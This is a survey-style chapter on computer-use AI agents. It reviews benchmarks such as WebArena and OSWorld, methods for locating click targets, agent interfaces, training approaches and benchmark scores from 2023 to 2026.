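Zhou and colleagues built WebArena from open-source web software and filled it with data from real sites. It has a shop with about 90,000 products, a Reddit-style forum with 127,390 posts, a copy of the code-hosting service GitLab with 300 projects, and the management pages of an online store. Agents can also use a map, a calculator, a notepad, an offline copy of Wikipedia and some manuals. Researchers host everything themselves because live sites change and often block bots. They can reset each site to its starting state in a minute or less.

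The benchmark has 812 tasks. In one, the agent has to say when the user last bought shampoo, which means searching through more than 35 past orders. In a harder one, it has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out a route between them on the map and add the route to a file on GitLab.

In the main tests, agents read each page as an accessibility tree and chose elements by number. They could click, hover, type, press keys and scroll. They could also use a few browser commands, such as ones for opening a tab or going to a web address.

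Some earlier benchmarks compared an agent's actions with a recorded solution, so an agent that took a different route lost marks. WebArena tests the outcome instead. If the task is to ask a forum whether a person needs a car in New York, a program checks that the user's latest post is in the "nyc" section and contains "a car in NYC". If the task is to answer a question, the program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and uses GPT-4 to judge the match when the wording could vary.

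Zhou and colleagues put two worked examples in the prompt, so their agents were few-shot. A few of the tasks were impossible, and the prompt told the agent to answer "N/A" if it thought a task was one of these. With this instruction, GPT-4 answered "N/A" to 54.9% of the possible tasks and succeeded on 11.70% of all tasks. Without it, GPT-4's success rate rose to 14.41%, the best result for any agent in the study. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks.

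Success on one task did not reliably predict success on similar ones. The researchers used templates to write several versions of most tasks, such as copying one project on GitLab or copying every project from one company. GPT-4 completed every version for only four of the 61 templates they examined. GPT-3.5 often made up answers, repeated invalid actions or ran out of steps. The agents chose elements by number, so misplaced clicks cannot explain these failures.

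Agents have since done much better, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) lists 64.2% for a model called Qwen-CUA on the original version of WebArena.

### OSWorld

OSWorld tested agents outside the browser as well as in it, using 369 tasks that Xie and colleagues wrote for Ubuntu Linux. The tasks cover web browsing, email, documents, spreadsheets, slides, image editing, video, programming and file management, and 101 of them involve more than one program. Many start partway through, with files already open. At the end, a script checks the result, for example whether the browser still holds any cookies from Amazon. The tasks and their 134 checking functions took about 1,800 hours to prepare.

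The agent acts by writing Python code for pyautogui, a library that operates the mouse and keyboard, so it can issue single actions or put a click inside a loop. It can also wait, or declare the task finished or impossible. Xie and colleagues objected that the action sets in MiniWoB++ and WebArena left out things people do, such as right-clicking, and so limited what an agent could learn.

They tested four kinds of observation, with a limit of 15 steps per task:

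| What the agent received | How it aimed a click | Best model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | Worked out a point from the listed positions | GPT-4 | 12.24% |
| Screenshot | Found the point by sight | Gemini Pro Vision | 5.80% |
| Screenshot and accessibility tree | Either way | GPT-4V | 12.17% |
| Screenshot with numbered boxes, and a text list of the elements | Gave the number of a box | GPT-4V | 11.77% |

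GPT-4V is the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Computer science students completed 72.36% of the tasks without having seen them or used the programs before.

Even these low scores overstate the agents' abilities, because 30 of the tasks are impossible and an agent gets full credit for saying so. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 8.1%, more than any of the agents that worked from screenshots alone.

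Xie and colleagues first put worked examples in the prompt, but with screenshots alone the agent succeeded only 2.79% of the time. They replaced the examples with the agent's own last three observations and actions, so the results in the table are zero-shot. The examples they tried did not solve the problem, but this comparison can't establish that they did harm, because the first version also lacked a history.

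XLANG Lab, which developed OSWorld, later corrected faulty tasks in the benchmark (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*, 2025). In June 2026 it released a much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take agents over 250 steps on average, up from under 30.

### Screenshots and accessibility trees

Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17%, and that of GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, from 5.03% to 11.21%, but Gemini Pro Vision's fell from 5.80% to 3.48%. GPT-4V gained most in everyday programs such as the browser and the email client, where its success rate rose from 7.58% to 24.50%. On tasks involving several programs, GPT-4V did slightly worse with the tree.

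The tree gives the name and position of each element, so an agent that has it does not need to recognise an icon or estimate where it is. These scores alone do not show which of the two helped more, but Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts from the different settings and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent often described the right steps in its code comments and then clicked in the wrong place.

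The researchers attributed the poor aim to most models having trained on images with a much lower resolution than a modern screen, and to the internet having little detailed data on how people operate software. In their tests, agents that used only screenshots did better with higher-resolution images.

Agents also failed for reasons other than inaccurate clicking. When asked to reduce the brightness of a picture in the image editor GIMP, the agent could not identify the right menu and opened menus at random until it ran out of steps. GPT-4V handled 28 tasks fairly well with numbered boxes, but moving or shrinking the windows, or cluttering the screen, cut its success rate on those tasks by roughly 60% to 80%.

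Accessibility trees can be too long or incomplete. A raw tree in OSWorld could run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so the researchers had to filter it heavily. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of a million home pages in which 95.9% had accessibility errors, such as missing labels. Because of such problems, Xie and colleagues thought that agents should eventually work from screenshots alone, although agents scored lowest in this setting.

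### SeeAct: describing a step and finding its target

*GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the difficulty lay in locating the page element to act on. Its agent, SeeAct, handled each step in two stages. GPT-4V first looked at a screenshot and described the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a truck rental site. The second stage matched this description to an element of the page.

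The researchers compared three automatic ways of doing the second stage. In the first, GPT-4V output the target's text and type, and software searched the page's code for a match. In the second, a small model shortlisted 50 elements, and GPT-4V chose from their HTML text. In the third, GPT-4V received a screenshot with the shortlisted elements in numbered boxes and output the number of one. For comparison, they used "oracle" grounding, in which a person read GPT-4V's description and picked out the matching element.

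They tested these methods on recorded pages from Mind2Web, a collection of over 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites. The figures below are averages over three groups of 30 tasks.

| How SeeAct found the target | Steps correct |
|---|---|
| Search by text and type | 16% |
| Numbered boxes | 19% |
| Choice from a text list | 38% |
| A person (oracle) | 63% |

GPT-4V therefore described many correct steps that no automatic method could turn into the right click. The gap was smaller on live websites, where an agent could recover from a mistake or take a different route. On 90 live tasks, SeeAct completed 51.1% with oracle grounding and 37.8% with the text list. It still failed on almost half the tasks when a person did the grounding, so better grounding could have solved only part of the problem.

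The same study also compared prompting with fine-tuning. On recorded pages, FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Mind2Web, did better than SeeAct with the text list. It led by 13 percentage points on sites that appeared in its training data but by only two on unfamiliar kinds of site. On live sites, FLAN-T5-XL completed just 8.9% of tasks. Zheng and colleagues concluded that prompting was the better choice for an agent meant to work on any website, but that fine-tuning could still be worthwhile for a single site.

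### Numbered boxes and pointing models

Researchers tried two main ways to make models click more accurately. One was to put numbered marks on the image given to the model. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced this method, which made GPT-4V much better at picking out regions of the image.

Marking elements with numbered boxes worked less well on web pages, which contain far more small items. Zheng and colleagues looked at 100 steps that GPT-4V had described correctly but for which it gave the wrong box number. In 54 of them, the target had no box and the model made up a number. In the other 46, the model found the right element but read the label of a different one.

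In OSWorld, GPT-4V did about twice as well with numbered boxes as with a plain screenshot. The boxes may have contributed little, though, because the agent also received a text list of the elements, and it did no better than with an unmarked screenshot and the accessibility tree. Boxes also clutter the screenshot, since a spreadsheet can need one for every cell. Because each box identifies a whole element, it doesn't help when the agent has to click a particular point inside that element.

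The other fix was to add a second model that only locates elements on the screen. Gou and colleagues trained one called UGround. A general model takes the screenshot and writes a description of the target, such as "the heart button under the Pokémon shirt", and UGround returns the coordinates to click.

The model's training data was easy to produce because a web page exists both as code and as a picture. Software can read an element's exact position from the code and pair it with the screenshot and a generated description. Together with some existing data from Android phones, this method yielded 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots.

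Gou and colleagues then tested pointing on its own with ScreenSpot, a set of 1,272 short instructions with screenshots from phones, desktops and websites. GPT-4 hit the target 16.2% of the time, GPT-4o 18.3% and UGround 73.3%. UGround did well on desktop programs, although its training data included no desktop screenshots.

If a task needs three clicks and the agent cannot correct a miss, it will succeed roughly 0.6% of the time with GPT-4o's accuracy and 39% of the time with UGround's. Real agents can try again or use the keyboard, which is probably how agents in OSWorld completed as many tasks as they did.

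With UGround, coordinate-level actions did about as well as element-level ones. The table shows results with GPT-4 as the planner.

| Test | Choice from a text list | Numbered boxes | UGround coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct elements on recorded Mind2Web pages | 42.3% | 25.6% | 44.8% |
| Tasks on live websites | 21.1% | – | 23.1% |
| Tasks in Android apps | 30.6% | 25.4% | 31.0% |

The leads over the text list were small, and with GPT-4o as the planner, agents using the text list did better on live websites. But the UGround agents worked from screenshots alone, so they could in principle operate a program whose code they could not read.

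Agents still failed most tasks even with more accurate pointing. Gou and colleagues found that planning errors were the most common cause of failure. In these cases, the planner usually described the wrong element, and sometimes one that did not exist. UGround made the most errors on unusual icons on phones and desktops, such as the stylised dollar sign of the payment app Zelle.

The strongest models no longer need either fix. After much more training on screens, they now write click coordinates as ordinary text (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026, *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*).

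### Cradle: one interface for games and office software

In *Cradle*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took the argument for a general interface further than Kim and colleagues had. They defined "General Computer Control" as the ability to master any computer task with the screen and audio as input and only keyboard and mouse actions as output. They argued that agents did not generalize across programs mainly because researchers had designed different observations and actions for each one.

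The Cradle agent used GPT-4o but did not process sound. After each action, the model received a short video of the screen, judged whether the action had worked, and chose what to do next. It also wrote functions for key presses and mouse movements, which the harness stored for reuse. For example, if a game showed on screen which key opens a menu, Cradle could write a function to press that key. Cradle could also hold a key down and set the speed of the mouse, which many games require.

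The researchers tried Cradle on four commercial games and ran most tasks five times:

| Game | What Cradle did |
|---|---|
| Red Dead Redemption 2, a Western adventure | Completed the first two story missions, which take a new player about 40 minutes, but won a night-time gunfight in only one run of five |
| Stardew Valley, a farming game | Grew and harvested a parsnip in four runs of five, but completed a shopping trip in only one |
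| Dealer's Life 2, a pawnshop game | Made an average profit of 39.6% over a week |
| Cities: Skylines, a city-building game | Supplied enough electricity in every run, but enough water in only one of five |

In the city game, the agent often left a gap in the water pipes. When a person corrected up to three such mistakes, the average maximum population rose from 450 to 850. GPT-4o also struggled to tell where objects were in Stardew Valley, despite the game's simple graphics.

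Cradle was less successful in ordinary software. Tan and colleagues gave it five tasks in each of five applications, including Chrome, Outlook and a video editor. It often failed to recognise the control it needed or did not press "Save". On OSWorld it succeeded 7.81% of the time, compared with 5.03% for GPT-4o working from screenshots without Cradle. The researchers attributed some of this gain to Cradle's ability to recognise impossible tasks, but its score was still slightly below the 8.1% that an agent would get by declaring every task impossible.

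These results show that one agent design could operate very different programs without an API, which no short list of web commands would have allowed. But Tan and colleagues still had to tailor the design somewhat, adding separate tools for detecting objects in each environment and pausing two of the games while waiting for the model's output.

### AgentOccam: fewer actions and shorter pages

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AgentOccam*, made almost the opposite change. They thought that language models did badly on websites partly because their training had taught them little about hovering, scrolling or keyboard shortcuts. They therefore left the model alone and simplified what it saw and did. In symbols, where *h* is the history and *a* is the model's output:

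π(*g*(*a*) | *h*) = π_LLM(*a* | *f*(*h*))

AgentOccam changed only *f*, the rules that rewrite the history before the model reads it, and *g*, the rules that turn the model's output into an action in the browser.

| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Kept from WebArena | `click`, `type`, `go_back`, `stop` |
| Removed | `noop` (do nothing), `hover`, `press`, `scroll`, `goto`, `go_forward` and three for managing tabs |
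| Added | `note` (save a fact), `go_home`, `branch` (start a new plan), `prune` (abandon a plan) |

Without scrolling, the agent had to receive the whole page at once. To make room, the harness merged duplicate labels and simplified the format of tables. For earlier pages, it kept only the elements the model had marked as important and the elements around them.

AgentOccam used GPT-4-turbo zero-shot, with no worked examples, and completed 43.1% of WebArena's tasks. Zhou and colleagues' agent completed 16.5% when Yang and colleagues ran it with the same model. The 26.6-percentage-point gain came entirely from the harness, which is strong evidence that interface design mattered a great deal for models of that generation.

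The original agent used about one in eight of its actions to jump to web addresses, although it was poor at remembering which address led where. It also tended to scroll up and down when it did not know what to do. After the first round of changes, it clicked and typed much more, and its average rose from 6.2 to 13.3 steps per task. Later changes to what it remembered reduced the average to about nine. The first round also added the `note` and `go_home` actions, so having fewer choices does not fully explain its effect.

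Not every kind of task benefited. On the 48 tasks that involved more than one website, AgentOccam completed seven and the original agent eight.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding instructions from SteP, an earlier agent with 14 human-written strategies for WebArena's tasks. This raised the success rate in the shop from 40.6% to 46.5%, but lowered it on the store management pages from 45.6% to 36.3% and reduced the overall score to 41.1%. In one forum task, a hint about where to find the full list of sections repeatedly led the agent away from the right one. Kim and colleagues had made a similar complaint about custom commands.

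AgentOccam does not clearly support either side of that argument. Its `click` and `type` actions work on any web page, so the agent was not limited to one site as WebShop's agents were. But it did better without several of the keyboard and mouse actions that were supposed to make agents general, and some of its new actions were custom commands for planning and taking notes.

### The 2023 claim after these tests

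Kim and colleagues were right that an agent using the keyboard and mouse could operate far more software than one limited to a list of web commands. OSWorld and Cradle showed this with spreadsheets, image editors and games. But the models of the time could not take advantage of this, because they usually clicked in the wrong place. This problem did not arise in RCI, because its agent did not have to work out where on the screen to click.

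Prompting without fine-tuning worked better for deciding what to do than for locating where to click. AgentOccam worked without any examples, and SeeAct beat a fine-tuned model on live websites. But none of the prompting methods enabled GPT-4 to locate click targets reliably from a screenshot alone, which UGround did after training on 10 million examples. In practice, an agent that had to click at coordinates needed some training on screens.

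The low success rates were also evidence against the idea that prompted agents could already handle open-ended tasks. They did not show whether custom commands would have worked better, because none of these researchers gave the same model purpose-built commands for the same tasks.

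## October 2024 to 2026: general models trained to work from the screen

After these failures, AI companies began training their general models to use a screen. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet control of a mouse and keyboard in October 2024, and OpenAI released a similar agent in January 2025. On the OSWorld benchmark, the best score for a model given only screenshots rose from 5.80% in the original tests to 86.0% in August 2026.

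### Claude and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent

Claude looked at a screenshot and counted how many pixels across and down to move the cursor. Anthropic said that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because without this skill the model struggled to give mouse commands. It also said it had trained Claude on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and that the model had generalised from them surprisingly quickly.

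If so, developers would not need recordings of every program people use. But Anthropic based its remark on what it observed during development, not on a controlled comparison of familiar and unfamiliar programs.

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes CUA, a model that combined GPT-4o's vision with reasoning developed through reinforcement learning. CUA worked from screenshots, without page code or commands for particular sites. Before each action, it reasoned in writing about the current and earlier screenshots. OpenAI also trained it to ask the user before steps such as entering login details, and to ignore prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

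OpenAI compared CUA with earlier agents that used the screen, mouse and keyboard, and with agents designed for browsing the web. One of the tests, WebVoyager, uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps.

| Test | CUA | Best earlier screen agent | Best earlier web agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

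On both web tests, CUA did as well as the best specialised agents, although it used an interface that also worked outside the browser. In 2024, agents had performed much worse when they worked from screenshots alone. CUA's results suggested that training could close much of that gap.

OpenAI also gave CUA some everyday tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Task | Successes |
|---|---|
| Make a shopping list in Todoist, a to-do app | 10 |
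| Make a Spotify playlist of 1990s hits | 10 |
| Check whether Target has a deal on a particular canned drink | 9 |
| Find a London venue, with detailed instructions | 8 |
| Find the same venue, with fewer details | 3 |
| Format a text in an online HTML editor | 4 |
| Find an energy-efficient house in Seattle | 3 |

For the venue search, the more successful prompt gave exact hours instead of "the entire day" and told the agent to look at the site's filters. Ten attempts are too few to measure the difference precisely, but Kim and colleagues had also found that a short comment about how a menu worked could replace several worked examples.

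OpenAI wrote that CUA struggled with interfaces it had rarely encountered in training. It often resorted to trial and error and made many mistakes when editing text. Anthropic's model may have generalised quickly from a few programs, but in early 2025 an agent's skill still depended on how familiar the program was.

### Learning where to click

Aggarwal and Welleck divide the progress since 2024 into three phases: training models to locate things on a screen, letting them practise in specially built environments, and making them faster.

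Developers can automatically generate examples that train a model to locate things on the screen, as Gou and colleagues did for UGround. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes adding information from programs' documentation to such examples for three open models released in November 2026. A model may need this information to find the right button, because a button's appearance does not always show what it does.

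A current general model might click a "Buy" button by generating `click(905, 610)` one token at a time, the same way it writes a sentence.

Research on robots suggests that this method may be precise enough for a screen with a million or more points. Most designers of robot models add a separate component to produce movements, largely because writing them as text seems too crude. Aggarwal and Welleck tested whether that component was necessary by training a general model with 9 billion parameters to write the movements of two robot arms as text. It succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 59% for π0.5, a specialised robot model trained on the same 1,000 demonstrations.

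Models are now very good at locating targets on a screen. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model hit the target 92.7% of the time on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test that uses high-resolution screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9%. In 2024, GPT-4o scored only 18.3% on ScreenSpot, an easier test.

### Practice in built environments

An agent also has to learn which clicks will complete a task, so developers build environments that contain a task, the software needed to do it and a way to check the result.

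In an example from NorthCUA, a user wants a PDF of some invoices with the overdue ones highlighted. The environment supplies a workbook of invoices and a spreadsheet program. When the agent finishes, a checker opens the saved PDF and inspects the highlighting.

The team trained its models in three stages. The first used records of agents completing tasks and examples of locating controls, which together contained over four million interaction steps in dozens of applications. The second fine-tuned the models on a smaller set of long workflows whose results had passed a check. An agent trained only on successful records may make a mistake that leads to a situation those records don't cover, so in the third stage the models practised on their own through reinforcement learning.

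NorthCUA uses a method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. In simplified form, attempt *i* receives the score

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

where *r*ᵢ is its reward and *r̄* is the average reward of the group. Training makes the actions in attempts with positive scores more likely, and those in attempts with negative scores less likely. Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0, and one attempt in four succeeds. The successful attempt then scores 0.75 and each of the others −0.25.

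If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing. The NorthCUA team therefore chose tasks that the model completed only some of the time. For tasks that were still too hard, the harness could save the state of the software at verified milestones so later attempts could start partway through. This produced successful records for the next round of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues had faced the same lack of rewards in 2018, when random clicking almost never completed a form.

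Building these environments by hand takes a lot of work. Aggarwal and Welleck say that automated methods, including their earlier project Gym-Anything, generate tasks, prepare the software and check outcomes on a large scale.

Developers disagree about how much recorded human activity a model needs. In July 2025, XLANG Lab attributed the success of ByteDance's UI-TARS models and OpenCUA, which the lab had helped develop, mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. It considered them the most successful models with public technical details. Aggarwal and Welleck want robotics developers to follow the same path as developers of computer-use agents, and expect reinforcement learning environments to matter more than recordings in robotics. NorthCUA's use of agents' own successful attempts suggests that such attempts can now replace many human recordings, at least when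 developers start with a capable model.

### The repair of OSWorld

A faulty checker can reward the wrong behaviour in training or give an agent the wrong score in a test. By July 2025, users of OSWorld had reported about 300 problems with its tasks, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

Some tasks had stopped working because websites had changed. One required a download option that the site had removed, and other sites had started blocking automated visitors. Other tasks had several valid solutions, but the checker accepted only one. For example, when asked to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, an agent could reasonably double-space the blank line between them or leave it alone. The designers had also marked one customisation of the VS Code editor as impossible, but agents did it by installing an extension.

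XLANG Lab mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would remain roughly comparable with old ones. It then reran many agents under the same conditions. OpenAI's CUA scored 31.3% with a limit of 50 steps, below the 38.1% OpenAI had reported. The two tests used different harnesses and versions of the tasks, so the gap does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong.

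### Passing the human score

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results, distinguishes between models that worked from the screen alone and agents that could also run code or read the accessibility tree. The models in the table used only the screen and had a limit of 100 steps.

| Date of result | Model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 23.0% |
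| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 | 53.1% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% |
| April 2026 | H Company's Holo3 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

In December 2025, Simular's Agent S3 achieved the first official result above the human score of 72.4%. It scored 72.6%, but it could run code and chose the best of ten attempts at each task. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 75.0% for GPT-5.4, up from 47.3% for GPT-5.2, according to the technology news site DevStyler. Kimi K2.6 and Holo3 then passed the human score in official tests while working only from the screen.

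Agents can now do tasks of this kind more reliably than the computer science students who set the human score. The students did not know the tasks or the programs in advance, so experienced users would probably do better. They also took the original version of the test, so faults in its checkers may have caused some of their failures.

Part of the rise in success rates since 2024 comes from giving agents more steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 42.9% of the time with 15 steps, the limit in the original tests. Its success rate rose to 58.1% with 50 steps and 62.9% with 100. Even with 15 steps, its success rate was about seven times that of the best agent working from screenshots in 2024.

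Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a single run, so its 2.6-point lead over Claude Opus 5 could be due to chance. Holo3 is a specialised model with only 35 billion parameters, but training for computer use allowed it to beat every general model on the official list in April 2026.

### OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. The tasks include filing an expense claim and completing an application for a US student visa document. Most tasks require agents to use information from one program or service in another. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. The researchers host 31 websites themselves, which avoids some of the original benchmark's problems.

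Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the results, reports the strict score, which is the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task, with checkpoints weighted by importance.

Suppose an expense claim has 27 equally weighted checkpoints and the agent gets only one date wrong. It scores 96% on the partial measure and zero on the strict one. Someone who checks the form before sending it might need only a few seconds to correct the date. If no one checks it, the strict score better reflects whether the agent did the job.

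Steel.dev, which tracks published scores for agents, lists results from the benchmark's designers, model developers and outside runs. Snorkel AI and Simular both ran tests and also helped create the benchmark.

| Agent | Who ran the test | Partial | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 researchers | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
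| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | – |
| Sai | Simular | 73.0% | 28.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1's strict score is equivalent to completing 45 of the 108 tasks. Its partial score of 77.9% implies that it averaged about 62% of the available marks on the other 63. Its failures were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had passed each checkpoint independently 77.9% of the time, it would almost never have passed all 27.

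The two measures can rank agents differently. Simular's Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark 1.3 but completed fewer tasks in full. A partial score above 70% does not mean that an agent completes 70% of its tasks, and it cannot be compared directly with a success rate on the original OSWorld.

Even partial scores are hard to compare across models, because Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for its test of Claude Fable 5.1, and OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a subset of tasks that works without internet access. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) reported in September that no one had updated the official leaderboard since 25 June, so most newer scores come from the companies that made the models. Other tests have produced results similar to some of these scores. Anthropic reported a partial score of 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, and Snorkel AI measured 68.3%.

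The number of steps matters more for some models than for others. With standard tool calls, Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 20.3% after 150 steps and 49.1% after 500. GPT-5.5, which could send several actions at once, improved only from 46.7% to 49.5%, and its strict score, which counts only finished tasks, stayed at 13.0%.

### Speed and the latest models

GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation of OSWorld 2.0. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes, and its partial score of 65.7% was seven points lower than Astra's. The median time for people was longer, at 1.6 hours, but it covers the full set of tasks. Finding and correcting an agent's mistakes can also use up the time it saves.

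Agents spend much of their time generating text. The NorthCUA team built a faster version of its smallest model that chooses directly among a limited set of actions and writes text only when it needs to. On web tasks that both versions completed, the faster one took less than half as long on average. WebShop's BERT agent had also chosen from a list of buttons, but it did so because it could not generate text.

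In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported partial scores on the offline tasks of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1:

| Model | Partial score on OSWorld 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, almost six points above its predecessor, but this score is not directly comparable with the earlier series. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.9 points higher in Anthropic's test on the new version of the benchmark than in OpenAI's test on version 2.0, so the new version or Anthropic's settings probably made high scores easier to get.

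OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional workflows, at less than a third of the cost. GPT-6 Astra had scored 59.3%, so the new model's score is about 64.5% if the test has not changed.

### "Zero-shot" after computer-use training

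These models still count as zero-shot agents when they are given a new task without a worked example. But the companies have trained them in much of what Kim and colleagues put in a prompt, such as the format of a click and the usual way to operate a menu.

In 2025, XLANG Lab tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that it described as not specifically trained for computer use. With 100 steps, o3 completed 23.0% of tasks from screenshots, compared with 5% for GPT-4o. XLANG Lab took this as a sign that better general training could improve computer use.

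When researchers paired o3 with Jedi-7B, a small model trained to locate things on a screen, the success rate rose to 51.0%. As with GPT-4V in SeeAct, o3 could apparently plan many more tasks than it could carry out alone. Adding Jedi also changed the harness, however, so the gain may not come from better pointing alone. Outsiders also do not know how much screen data o3's general training included.

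None of these results shows how well a current model would do without computer-use training. It would probably beat o3, because general reasoning and vision have improved since then, but nobody can infer its score from the results of models that had such training. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model in the same harness, one trained on computer use and one not. Gur and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2022 by training the same network with and without earlier training on text. Only the companies that own the largest commercial models could run this test on them.

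The NorthCUA team found that its last two training stages improved performance on desktop and web tasks at all three model sizes. This is good evidence that further training on complete workflows helps. But the models had learned to locate controls and operate software before these stages, so the results do not show what they could have done without any computer-use training.

### A test on newly built programs

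In November 2026, Aggarwal and Welleck reported the best test so far of whether an agent can use unfamiliar programs, which is a separate question from whether it needed computer-use training. They built four new programs and had the same agent use them to enter four competitions at a computer vision conference. The tasks were to move through buildings and to mark objects in 3D scans and videos.

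The agent used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with the same system prompt and the same mouse and keyboard actions throughout. Aggarwal and Welleck did not tune it for any of the competitions. They gave it each task, instructions for the program and any reference images or videos.

| Competition | What the agent did in the program | Place | Agent's score | Best other score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
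| OpenSUN3D | Explored a 3D scan and clicked on the part needed for an action, such as a drawer handle | 1st | 25.88 | 21.45 |
| MeViSv2-Text | Marked the objects in a video that matched a description | 2nd | 86.72 | 90.81 |
| DialNav | Moved through panoramic images while asking a guide for directions | 3rd | 65.26 | – |
| VLNVerse | Moved through a 3D scene to a described destination | 6th | 87.30 | 90.70 |

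Each competition used a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. Sixth place was still a strong result, because the agent followed the expected routes more closely than all but two of the 74 entries.

The programs were new, so the agent could not have memorised how to use them. This makes the results stronger evidence of transfer than another high score on OSWorld, where developers have had years to train models on similar tasks. The agent also had to explore a scene and respond to what it found rather than repeat a familiar sequence of clicks.

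But specialised models in the programs did part of the task. In the video competition, the agent clicked on an object, and a model called SAM3 outlined it and followed it through the video. The program for OpenSUN3D also used specialised models, including one fine-tuned on the dataset behind the competition. The agent decided where to look, what to click and which results to keep, but these models drew the outlines that the judges scored. The agent's first place therefore does not show that a general model could have done the whole task alone.

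Aggarwal and Welleck also designed the programs for their agent to use, with suitable controls and written instructions. Much ordinary software has neither. They did not test a version of Gemini without computer-use training. In their comparison, the model did about as well when it called the programs' functions as text, so the results did not depend on using a mouse.

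## 2024 to 2026: commands return as APIs, tools and command lines

While AI companies were training models to use the screen, other researchers gave agents ways to avoid it. Models had learned to click accurately, but a task could still take dozens of clicks, each followed by a new screenshot. In the tests reported in *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), each screenshot took up about 2,000 tokens of the model's input. One command can sometimes replace a series of clicks and screenshots.

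OpenAI used thousands of demonstrations to teach WebGPT its ten commands. A current agent may have hundreds of commands and learns what they do from short descriptions in its prompt or from documentation it looks up when needed. The software's maker has often already written these commands for programmers. This weakens Kim and colleagues' objection that someone has to engineer every tool by hand, at least for software with a good API.

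### APIs on WebArena's websites

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared browsing with API calls on WebArena's replica websites, using three GPT-4o agents without fine-tuning. The browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree and clicked and typed. The API agent wrote Python code that called the sites' APIs and never opened a page. The hybrid agent could do either at each step.

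In one task, the agent had to count the changes a particular user had made to a project on GitLab. The browsing agent found the list of changes but had to scroll past those made by other people. It ran out of steps after 15 and answered that the user had made none. The API agent used three lines of code to request the list, read it as data and count the entries with the user's name.

GitLab's API has 988 endpoints, the separate operations a program can request. Their full documentation would not fit in a prompt. For sites with more than 100 endpoints, the prompt therefore gave a one-line description of each, and the agent could call a tool to read the full documentation for the ones it needed.

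The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

| Site | Endpoints | API quality | Browsing | API | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 988 | Good | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 53 | Good | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 556 | Fair | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Store management | 556 | Fair | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 31 | Poor | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| More than one site | – | – | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
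| All tasks | – | – | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

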